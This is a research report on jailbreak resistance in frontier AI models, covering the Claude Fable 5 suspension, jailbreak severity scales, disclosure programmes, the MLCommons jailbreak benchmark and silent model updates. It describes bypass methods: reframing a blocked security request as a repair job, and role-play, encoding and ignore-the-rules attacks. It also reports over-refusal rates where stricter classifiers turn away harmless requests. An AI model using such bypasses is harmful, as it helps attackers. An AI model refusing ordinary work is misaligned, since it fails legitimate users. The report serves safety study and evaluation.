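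Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers not assume jailbreaks make a model less capable when they write a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release). Their evidence covers only Claude models, but the OpenAI result suggests the advice applies more widely. It also supports UK AISI's stricter standard, because attackers can evidently get answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's.

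### Why resistance is still unsolved

Attackers can keep changing their methods after a developer has settled on a defence. The best evidence is the repeated rounds on GPT-5.6, because UK AISI broke the system each time. The tests of Astra are evidence on the other side, because its training carried over to attackers not included in it, and four outside teams found nothing that qualified. Adapting may therefore come to take more time and resources. Davies doubts that adapting will stop working soon and thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated attackers.

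Harmful and legitimate requests also overlap, for example in computer security. Defenders write demonstration exploits to confirm that a flaw is real and to decide how urgently to fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that asked for such an exploit under its standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's configuration for vetted defenders. Vetting reduces this problem, but attackers can steal a vetted user's account, and a student or a small company may not get through the process.

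SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards are consistent with the common claim that stricter screening must raise over-refusal. The safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. At these rates, if 100 of every million biology requests were harmful, the change would stop about 17 more harmful requests and turn away about 37,000 more harmless ones. SecureBio's harmless requests may be more sensitive than everyday ones, so the real number of harmless requests turned away could be much lower.

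But over-refusal does not always rise. It fell for Astra across all subjects combined, and for Anthropic's newer classifiers. A better classifier can block more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. But setting any given classifier to block more harmful requests also makes it block more harmless ones. This trade-off can be severe with a crude classifier, like the one in the medical test.

For open-weight models, the problem is more basic, because a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. One possible answer is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. UK AISI assessed this method on open-weight protein models in October 2026. It found the method effective and selective but not necessarily durable, because users may be able to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further. This is the strongest of the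 four reasons, and better classifiers don't address it.

### What delay is worth

Safeguards can be useful without being unbreakable. UK AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable systems create an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know about a dangerous ability but most malicious people can't yet use it easily. In that time, software companies can fix flaws that the new models find, and governments can prepare for the rest. On this view, safeguards should be judged by whether they hold for long enough, against enough people, to allow this work.

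UK AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Once a downloadable model has an ability, the safeguards on closed models no longer do much to keep it from anyone. Strengthening those safeguards therefore gives temporary protection, which for hacking seems to last about half a year and has been getting shorter.

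Seven hours is the time a specialist needs to break the safeguards, whereas the buffer of several months depends mainly on people without such skills. They may give up or turn to a weaker model if a system withstands every known public attack, as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did in July 2026. The protection is much less useful against a government or criminal group that can hire specialists.

How well safeguards protect a system also depends on what happens after a specialist finds a jailbreak. Once someone posts a universal jailbreak that took seven hours to find, others can copy it in minutes. Until the developer fixes it, the system is no better protected than the one that was jailbroken in ten minutes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers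 who discover one have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

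## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and reported it to the company. Within days the US government had restricted access to the model, and Anthropic had shut it off for every customer until 1 July. The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no agreed scale for measuring it.

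### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that redirect requests about cybersecurity, and most about biology and chemistry, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers in a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another partner sent single-turn requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic also warned that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks, and that UK AISI had made progress towards one in brief initial testing.

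*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic about the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not only Anthropic's.

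On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

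Accounts conflict about the hours before the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the flaw or to pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the first call included no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused a fix. Both accounts could be partly true, since an official might well have taken a request for evidence as a refusal.

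### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics. Outside the letter, officials connected this concern to the jailbreak. CyberScoop reports their reasoning that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too.

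In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official also said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. That would be a reason to delay any model with these abilities, jailbroken or not. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

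In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reports. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government was probably less concerned about weak safeguards than about the damage the model could do if they failed.

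The government's legal authority was also in doubt. Export controls clearly cover technology that leaves the country, but people use Fable 5 over the internet while the model stays on its servers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's authority plausible but finds it far from clear that remote use counts as an export. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

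### What the jailbreak produced

Katie Moussouris, who designed Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the Amazon researchers' paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked for a security review but complied when they presented the task as a repair job. They then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

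Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), states that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions may refer to the same kind of output. A tester usually confirms a repair by running a test that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. Such a test also serves as a basic demonstration of an exploit.

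Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the output Amazon obtained gave an attacker nothing new.

Testing the method on known and planted flaws gives weaker evidence about what it could have obtained. Testers can check the answers, but if the flaws are easy to find, they can't tell whether a jailbreak gives access to a model's rarest abilities. According to officials cited by Fox Business, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, Mythos 5. Anthropic states that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos. To decide between these accounts, testers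 would need to apply the method to difficult flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't, and publish how often it worked.

### Two views of acceptable risk

Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. On this view, a jailbreak's severity depends on the most harmful thing the model could do without its safeguards. This standard makes some sense in the first hours after a report, when nobody knows how far the method extends and a mistake could do great harm. It also explains why officials might treat the same bypass as more urgent on Fable 5 than on a weaker model.

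However, the suspension would be unworkable as a lasting rule. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer has. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours that April. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

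Anthropic believed that a jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company expected some jailbreaks and aimed to make them either narrow or very expensive, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. It required customer data to be retained for 30 days for this purpose. Anthropic argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow finding would set a standard that halted new releases across the industry.

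This position assumes that the risk from models already on the market is acceptable, although the developers of those models may have made the same argument. It relies on monitoring to catch an attacker in time, but the company has published little that would let outsiders judge how often it does. It also depends on someone establishing that a jailbreak is narrow, and in June that was mostly Anthropic, which had just applied to list its shares.

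The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks is useful but not sharp. Anthropic defines a minor jailbreak as one that gets past the classifiers only for the probably harmless requests in their safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that UK AISI had a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to multi-turn agentic work within days. Anthropic calls this progress towards a universal jailbreak but maintains that none has been found. Outsiders can't check that claim without a stated threshold, such as FAR.AI's 75% of requests in a domain.

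The hours of testing are also weaker evidence than they seem. If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the discovery rate at about 3 per 1,000 hours. At that upper bound, 1,000 equally skilled people working for ten hours each after the release would find about 30. The real rate is probably much lower, because most members of the public are less skilled than bounty hunters and Anthropic counts thousands of hours across all its testers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5 also withstood FAR.AI's July tests. Still, a model can pass a long test before release and fail soon afterwards because far more people are trying to jailbreak it.

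The suspension order took effect at once, and officials set no public test that Anthropic had to pass to end it. A temporary suspension to test the method on harder targets would have been easier to defend. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department to explain its legal authority and provide its technical evaluations and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

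### The return

Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Her first prediction seems to have been wrong for this specific technique, but the second seems to have been right, because the classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

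If officials had ever held to a demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass, they gave it up by accepting this repair. The 99% figure applies to one known method, and Anthropic expects people to find others. The settlement therefore rests partly on three commitments by Anthropic, which Lutnick listed in his second letter: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter contains no criteria for bringing them back, no right to a hearing and no standard that applies to other developers.

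### What a jailbreak report needs to state

Much of the argument in June was about facts that a good report would have included. The table lists five of them, with what has become public about the Amazon finding.

| Fact | What a report should state | Public record for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Tasks and targets on which the method worked, and those on which it failed | Known and planted flaws, and one exploit demonstration |
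| Reliability | Number of successes and number of attempts | No rate before the repair, under 1% after it |
| Skill required | Expertise, time and manual steps | Several manual steps, but no figure for time |
| Added harm | Help that other available tools don't give | None found by Anthropic |
| Time to repair | Dates of the report, the fix and the retest | Repair ready within about three weeks |

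Breadth and added harm are easy to confuse. A method that works on a hundred tasks is nearly harmless if any model will help with them, while revealing a single unknown flaw in banking software is dangerous despite being narrow. Reports of reliability need to include the number of attempts, as with any other failure rate. Knowing how long a repair will take helps in deciding whether taking a model offline in the meantime is worth the disruption.

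### A severity scale

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Software security has had a similar shared scale for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10.

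An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth is how many different tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of it. The sum of the scores sets the level. The assessor may then raise the level, for example if no quick repair is possible, but may not lower it.

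A jailbreak with zero capability gain is scored CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon finding would probably have received that score. An assessor who believed the officials' account would have given it a high score for capability gain and perhaps on the other axes. The scale would have narrowed the dispute to the capability gain, which an experiment could measure.

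Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have rated highly. Today the same output would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Rating jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but as rival models improve, the same help will receive lower severity ratings, even if attackers can do just as much harm with it, or more.

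Adding the scores is also questionable. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else gets the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis, although the first may be far more dangerous. An assessor can correct for this by raising the level, but a developer grading its own model has a reason not to.

CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and then choose a response in proportion to the risk. Its four criteria overlap with Anthropic's, but it treats depth as a separate criterion. Depth is whether a method works for one exchange, for a whole conversation or throughout a long task by an AI agent. A single-turn jailbreak might reveal a fact, but an attacker who wants the model to carry out an intrusion needs one that keeps working.

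No shared scale for grading jailbreaks is in general use yet, but in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

### Who hears about a jailbreak

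Amazon's researchers had no trouble reaching Anthropic, and their chief executive could reach the Treasury Secretary. Most people who find a jailbreak have neither kind of access. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research training programme MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but he got only an automated reply.

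In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave described three faults in how developers handle reports of jailbreaks. Many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak, and Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but only from members of their bounty programmes who sign a non-disclosure agreement. These agreements can keep a finding secret indefinitely, even after the developer has fixed the flaw, and it is unclear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Finally, developers grade the reports themselves, often by rules they don't publish.

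Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules and accept reports year-round. They would keep non-disclosure agreements for full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers warn governments and other affected developers, and describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a set period. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would collect reports, grade them on one scale, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also pay researchers from a fund supported by the developers, and publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long repairs take.

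This approach is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's process, but it depends on developers choosing to take part. Anthropic has also partly adopted this approach. Its reporting channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no non-disclosure agreement, allows publication at an agreed time and lets researchers tell other companies. The channel offers no payment and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

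Google, by contrast, had already taken the position that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The new classifier for Fable 5 supports their view that fixes can be quick, but Anthropic has shown only that it stops the reported technique. A clearinghouse would also create a risk, because attackers would want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks.

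In the Fable 5 case, a clearinghouse could have given Anthropic and the government the same evidence and an independent grade on the same day. Officials might still have restricted the model, but Anthropic would have known what they wanted it to fix.

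## The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

Since 2025, MLCommons, the industry association behind AILuminate, has been developing a repeatable test of how well a whole model resists attack, which a buyer can't judge from a severity grade for one jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) presents the October release, the first version to run the procedure from end to end. Across the eight models tested, 11.08% of replies were unsafe when the testers put harmful requests plainly, and 18.65% were unsafe when they disguised the same requests with known jailbreaks.

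MLCommons calls the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap. If *u*ₚ is the share of unsafe replies to plain requests and *u*ₐ the share under attack, the gap is

*u*ₐ − *u*ₚ.

### The paired design

MLCommons sends each request to a model twice, first plainly and then under attack, with the same settings and the same judge. A higher failure rate under attack therefore can't come from harder requests, as it could in Cisco's two tests, which used different requests.

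The benchmark has 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property and sexual content. To choose them, the researchers sent AILuminate's public practice prompts to 12 models. They kept only requests that at least two models had answered unsafely, favoured those that most of the other models had handled safely, and had two people make the final selection. The 11.08% therefore doesn't estimate how often models fail on harmful requests in general. The method also excludes any request that all 12 models refused, although a jailbreak may matter most for those requests.

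All eight models are open-weight, so the results don't cover Claude, Gemini or the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Three are small (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five are large (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). MLCommons selected them mainly by recent downloads, with at most one model per company in each size class.

The average gap comes almost entirely from the small models. Their mean gap was about 21 points, so the five large ones must average slightly below zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. But MLCommons set the boundary between small and large at 31 billion parameters, which is Gemma 4 31B's size, and counting that model as small would bring the small models' average gap below 16 points. Qwen's gap may also be too high, because the researchers used the same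 model to write prompts for one of the attacks and to choose the settings for all of them.

The attacks fall into four families. Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request, and encoding abuse hides it in a code, unusual characters or a structured format. Overt carriers put the request inside a role-play, a template or an order to ignore the rules. Composition and ordering attacks split the request or rearrange its parts. None of the attacks is multi-turn or adapts to the target's replies.

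Role-play and templates succeeded most often, with 35.7% unsafe replies, followed by structured formats at 32.8%. Codes, direct orders and changes of spelling or wording produced between 12.0% and 14.9% unsafe replies, barely more than the plain requests. Some models may have failed to read the codes, so the rate for codes could rise as models improve. Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks but report on eleven, because the judge could not handle the one based on framing and deception. That category seems the closest to the persuasion that worked on Claude Fable 5.1, so its absence is a serious limitation.

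### Why the gap needs its baseline

Suppose one model's rate of unsafe replies rises from 2% to 10% under attack, and another's rises from 30% to 38%. Both have a gap of 8 points, but out of 1,000 attacks the first model gives 100 unsafe replies and the second gives 380. The second model already failed often without an attack, while the first model's rate rose fivefold, which suggests that its refusals depend heavily on how people word their requests.

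The results by category show the same problem:

| Category | Unsafe, plain (%) | Unsafe, under attack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | +9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | +8.60 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |

Under attack, the models gave unsafe replies slightly more often on sexual content than on violent crime. Ranking by the gap alone would still make violent crime the weakest category and sexual content the strongest. The gap is larger for violent crime because the models refused nearly all the plain requests in that category, which left more refusals for a jailbreak to overcome.

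The baselines also come from small samples. With 24 requests per category and eight models, each category has 192 plain replies. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three of those replies. For sexual content, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about ±5.7 points on the baseline alone, so the fall of 2.64 points could easily be due to chance.

MLCommons grades a model on its rate under attack, not on the gap between that rate and its rate on plain requests, so a developer can't improve the grade by making the model worse at refusing plain requests. As in AILuminate, every grade except the top one depends on comparison with a reference. Here the reference is the small model that ranked second on plain requests, and a different reference could change a model's grade even if the model behaved the same.

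### How the researchers checked the judge

The judge is a group of language models that scores each reply on two scales from 0 to 2. One measures how much practical help the reply gives, and the other measures how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable. In most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the reply unsafe, so a reply that endorses a crime counts as a failure even if it doesn't help anyone commit it.

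Maple and colleagues checked the judge against 859 replies that people had labelled. Nine reviewers each labelled the same 40 replies, and their agreement was high on the final verdict, at 0.88, but lower on the two scales, at 0.63 for practical help and 0.54 for acceptance. One person labelled the rest. The judge missed 16.4% of the replies labelled unsafe and wrongly flagged 37.9% of those labelled safe.

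The second figure can't apply to the benchmark itself. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies and caught most of the unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of all replies, but this judge flagged only 18.65% under attack. The labelled replies must have differed from the benchmark's, perhaps by being harder to judge. They came from only 15 requests, before the researchers added two of the attacks. The judge's true error rate on the benchmark is therefore unknown, and readers can't use the published rate to correct the results.

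Judge errors still affect the difference between the two rates. If the judge catches a share *t* of unsafe replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, and both shares are the same with and without an attack, the measured gap is (*t* − *f*) times the true gap. With *t* at 85% and *f* at 5%, a true gap of 10 points would measure as 8.

Unequal error rates in the judge can create an apparent gap where none exists. Suppose a model never gives an unsafe reply, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies to plain requests and 8% of its replies to disguised ones. The measured gap would be 6 points, not far below the 7.57 MLCommons reports. Maple and colleagues state that replies to jailbreaks are much harder to judge, so errors of this kind are likely. Measuring them would require separate error rates for plain requests and for each type of attack, but version 1.0 gives only overall rates.

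### From version 0.5 to version 1.0

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) introduced the resilience gap in *AILuminate Security*, with version 0.5 of the benchmark. They tested 39 unnamed text models and five models that also accept images. Every text model did worse under attack, and 35 of the 39 dropped at least one grade. The table compares the text results with those of version 1.0.

| | Version 0.5 (October 2025) | Version 1.0 (October 2026) |
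|---|---|---|
| Models | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Requests | 1,200 | 264 |
| Categories of harm | 12 | 11 |
| Unsafe replies, plain | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Unsafe replies, under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |
| Resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Unsafe replies the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe replies the judge wrongly flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |

Version 0.7, from February 2026, contains no results, and MLCommons (2026) says it was not a benchmark release. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to set out the four families of attack, with rules that assign every attack to exactly one type. It gives no failure rates because the judge might do much worse on some attacks than on others, which would make any ranking misleading. The paper also warns that without fixed types,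 a model can seem to improve when only the mix of attacks has changed.

That warning applies to the table, where the gap fell by more than half in a year but the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. Maple and colleagues say the fall is not direct evidence that models became safer. The three small models in version 1.0 have an average gap close to version 0.5's, so much of the fall may come from adding large models that showed little or no gap. Both versions used open-weight models, so MLCommons could partly answer the question by running version 1.0 on some of the original 39 models.

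MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* set out plans to release version 1.0 in early 2026, with a more accurate judge, several languages and wider coverage beyond text. Version 1.0 arrived about half a year late and covers only text, and its judge had a higher measured false-alarm rate than before. It does add named models, an explicit procedure for choosing them and fixed types of attack, all of which later versions will need for their results to be comparable.

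### Refusing anything that looks like an attack

Maple and colleagues warn that developers may train models to reject prompts with the features of a known jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. A model trained this way would score better without getting better at recognising harmful requests.

Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 10% of plain requests and to 30% of the same requests inside a well-known role-play script. Its developer then trains it to refuse anything that uses the script. The rate under attack drops to almost zero, and the gap between the attack rate and the plain rate goes from +20 points to about −10. But an attacker who writes a new story may still succeed 30% of the time. The training stops people who copy the script from a forum, but the score would make the protection look much broader than it is.

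MLCommons keeps its attacks secret to make this kind of training harder, but it takes all of them from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. A developer can train against the published techniques without knowing which ones the benchmark uses.

Two checks would help show what a model has learned. The first is to try attacks that differ in form from anything published, which tests whether the model's resistance extends beyond familiar jailbreaks. The second is to put harmless requests in attack form. In the detective novel example, a tester could use a role-play script to ask the chatbot what the weather is like in the opening chapter. If the chatbot answers the plain question but refuses the scripted one, it is reacting to the script. Testers need to send both forms because a model that refuses both may just be overcautious about the subject.

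The checks would also help explain the three negative gaps. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether those models are robust, failed to understand the disguised requests, refused them for their form or confused the judge. The first three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Harmful request in a fresh attack | Harmless request in a known attack |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the harmful goal | Usually refuses | Answers |
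| The model refuses familiar attack forms | Often complies | Refuses |
| The model can't understand the disguise | Depends on the new disguise | Gives a confused or irrelevant reply |

People would have to read a sample of the replies to find out whether the judge was at fault.

Ordinary tests of over-refusal could miss the problem. The safe prompts in XSTest, for instance, don't imitate jailbreaks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and includes a test of refusals under common attack techniques. A model that refused everything would score poorly. But unless some of the harmless requests were written in familiar attack forms, the index wouldn't detect a model that refuses those forms.

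New attacks are easier to find. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and takes its attacks from public competitions, where people have a reason to invent new ones. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to build benchmarks that testers can easily update with new prompts.

Maple and colleagues suggest that refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak may do society little harm. That is plausible for a coded message with an order to ignore all rules, which few people send for honest reasons, but less so for role-play, because many people write fiction with chatbots. Role-play and templates were also the most successful attacks in version 1.0, so developers have the strongest reason to train against them. Harmless role-play prompts would therefore be the most useful to add first. Maple and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately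 in future work.

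## Retesting and reporting when models change

A failure rate applies only to the system that testers attacked, but developers keep changing systems after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders can tell which system a published safety test describes. It covered nine companies that offer access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Seven of the nine publish safety figures, but none lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one in the safety report.

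A silent update is a change that a company makes without telling the public and that noticeably affects how a system behaves. The company may have retrained the model or changed a classifier, the model's standing instructions or the rules for choosing which model answers. Any of these changes can make jailbreaks easier or harder.

### What nine companies publish

The study's scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, release notes, the retirement of old models and the link between safety tests and live models. One researcher scored the companies using public documents and ordinary access to the models, and a co-author checked the evidence. Totals ranged from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of 37. A company with a low score may still follow practices that outsiders can't see.

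| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 |
| Keeps public release notes | 8 |
| Publishes safety figures | 7 |
| Compares safety between versions | 6 |
| Documents how customers can stay on one exact version | 5 |
| Has terms of service that permit independent benchmarking | 3 |
| Flags safety-related changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1, in part |
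| Lets outsiders link a live model to its safety report | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to a specific version | 0 |

Anthropic comes closest to linking a live model to its safety report. Each of its recent model names refers to one fixed version, and its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version. However, some of the card's figures on dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Outsiders also cannot check whether the classifiers and standing instructions now running match those used in the tests.

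This is a strict standard for a closed model. A company could meet a weaker one now by naming the exact version and configuration it tested, without revealing anything about how its safeguards work. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already goes further. It identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from the deployment's contents that changes if they change. A tester who records the hash can check later whether the deployment is the same, but must still trust Replicate to report the hash correctly.

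The lack of version-specific policies matters for jailbreak tests because the policy determines what counts as a failure. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but to let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. A test that counts help with finding these vulnerabilities as harmful would record this intended change as a loss of resistance. In July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to block. A similar list for every version would let testers separate intended changes from failures.

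### One name, several systems

Many companies offer an alias, a fixed name that points to whichever model version they currently recommend. DeepSeek has kept the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. DeepSeek announced these changes, but a failure rate reported for "deepseek-chat" without a date could still refer to any of the ten releases.

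Safety reports can leave unclear which model version was tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers use dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't list which dated version produced which result.

An exact model version doesn't fully identify the system tested if the safeguards around the model change. Claude Fable 5 kept its name when it returned on 1 July with a new classifier (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic changed the biology safeguards in August, so the name covered at least three configurations in about three months. Franco's study first appeared in June and FAR.AI tested in July, so their results for "Fable 5" may describe different systems.

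The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own developer service does not. Hosts may store a model's parameters at lower precision to save money. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI discloses this for each model. A customer should therefore look for a test of the service they will use, or run one.

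### Two current system cards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, each with a system card, a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol. Anthropic's card covers one model released as two products, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is still for the public and Mythos for vetted organisations.

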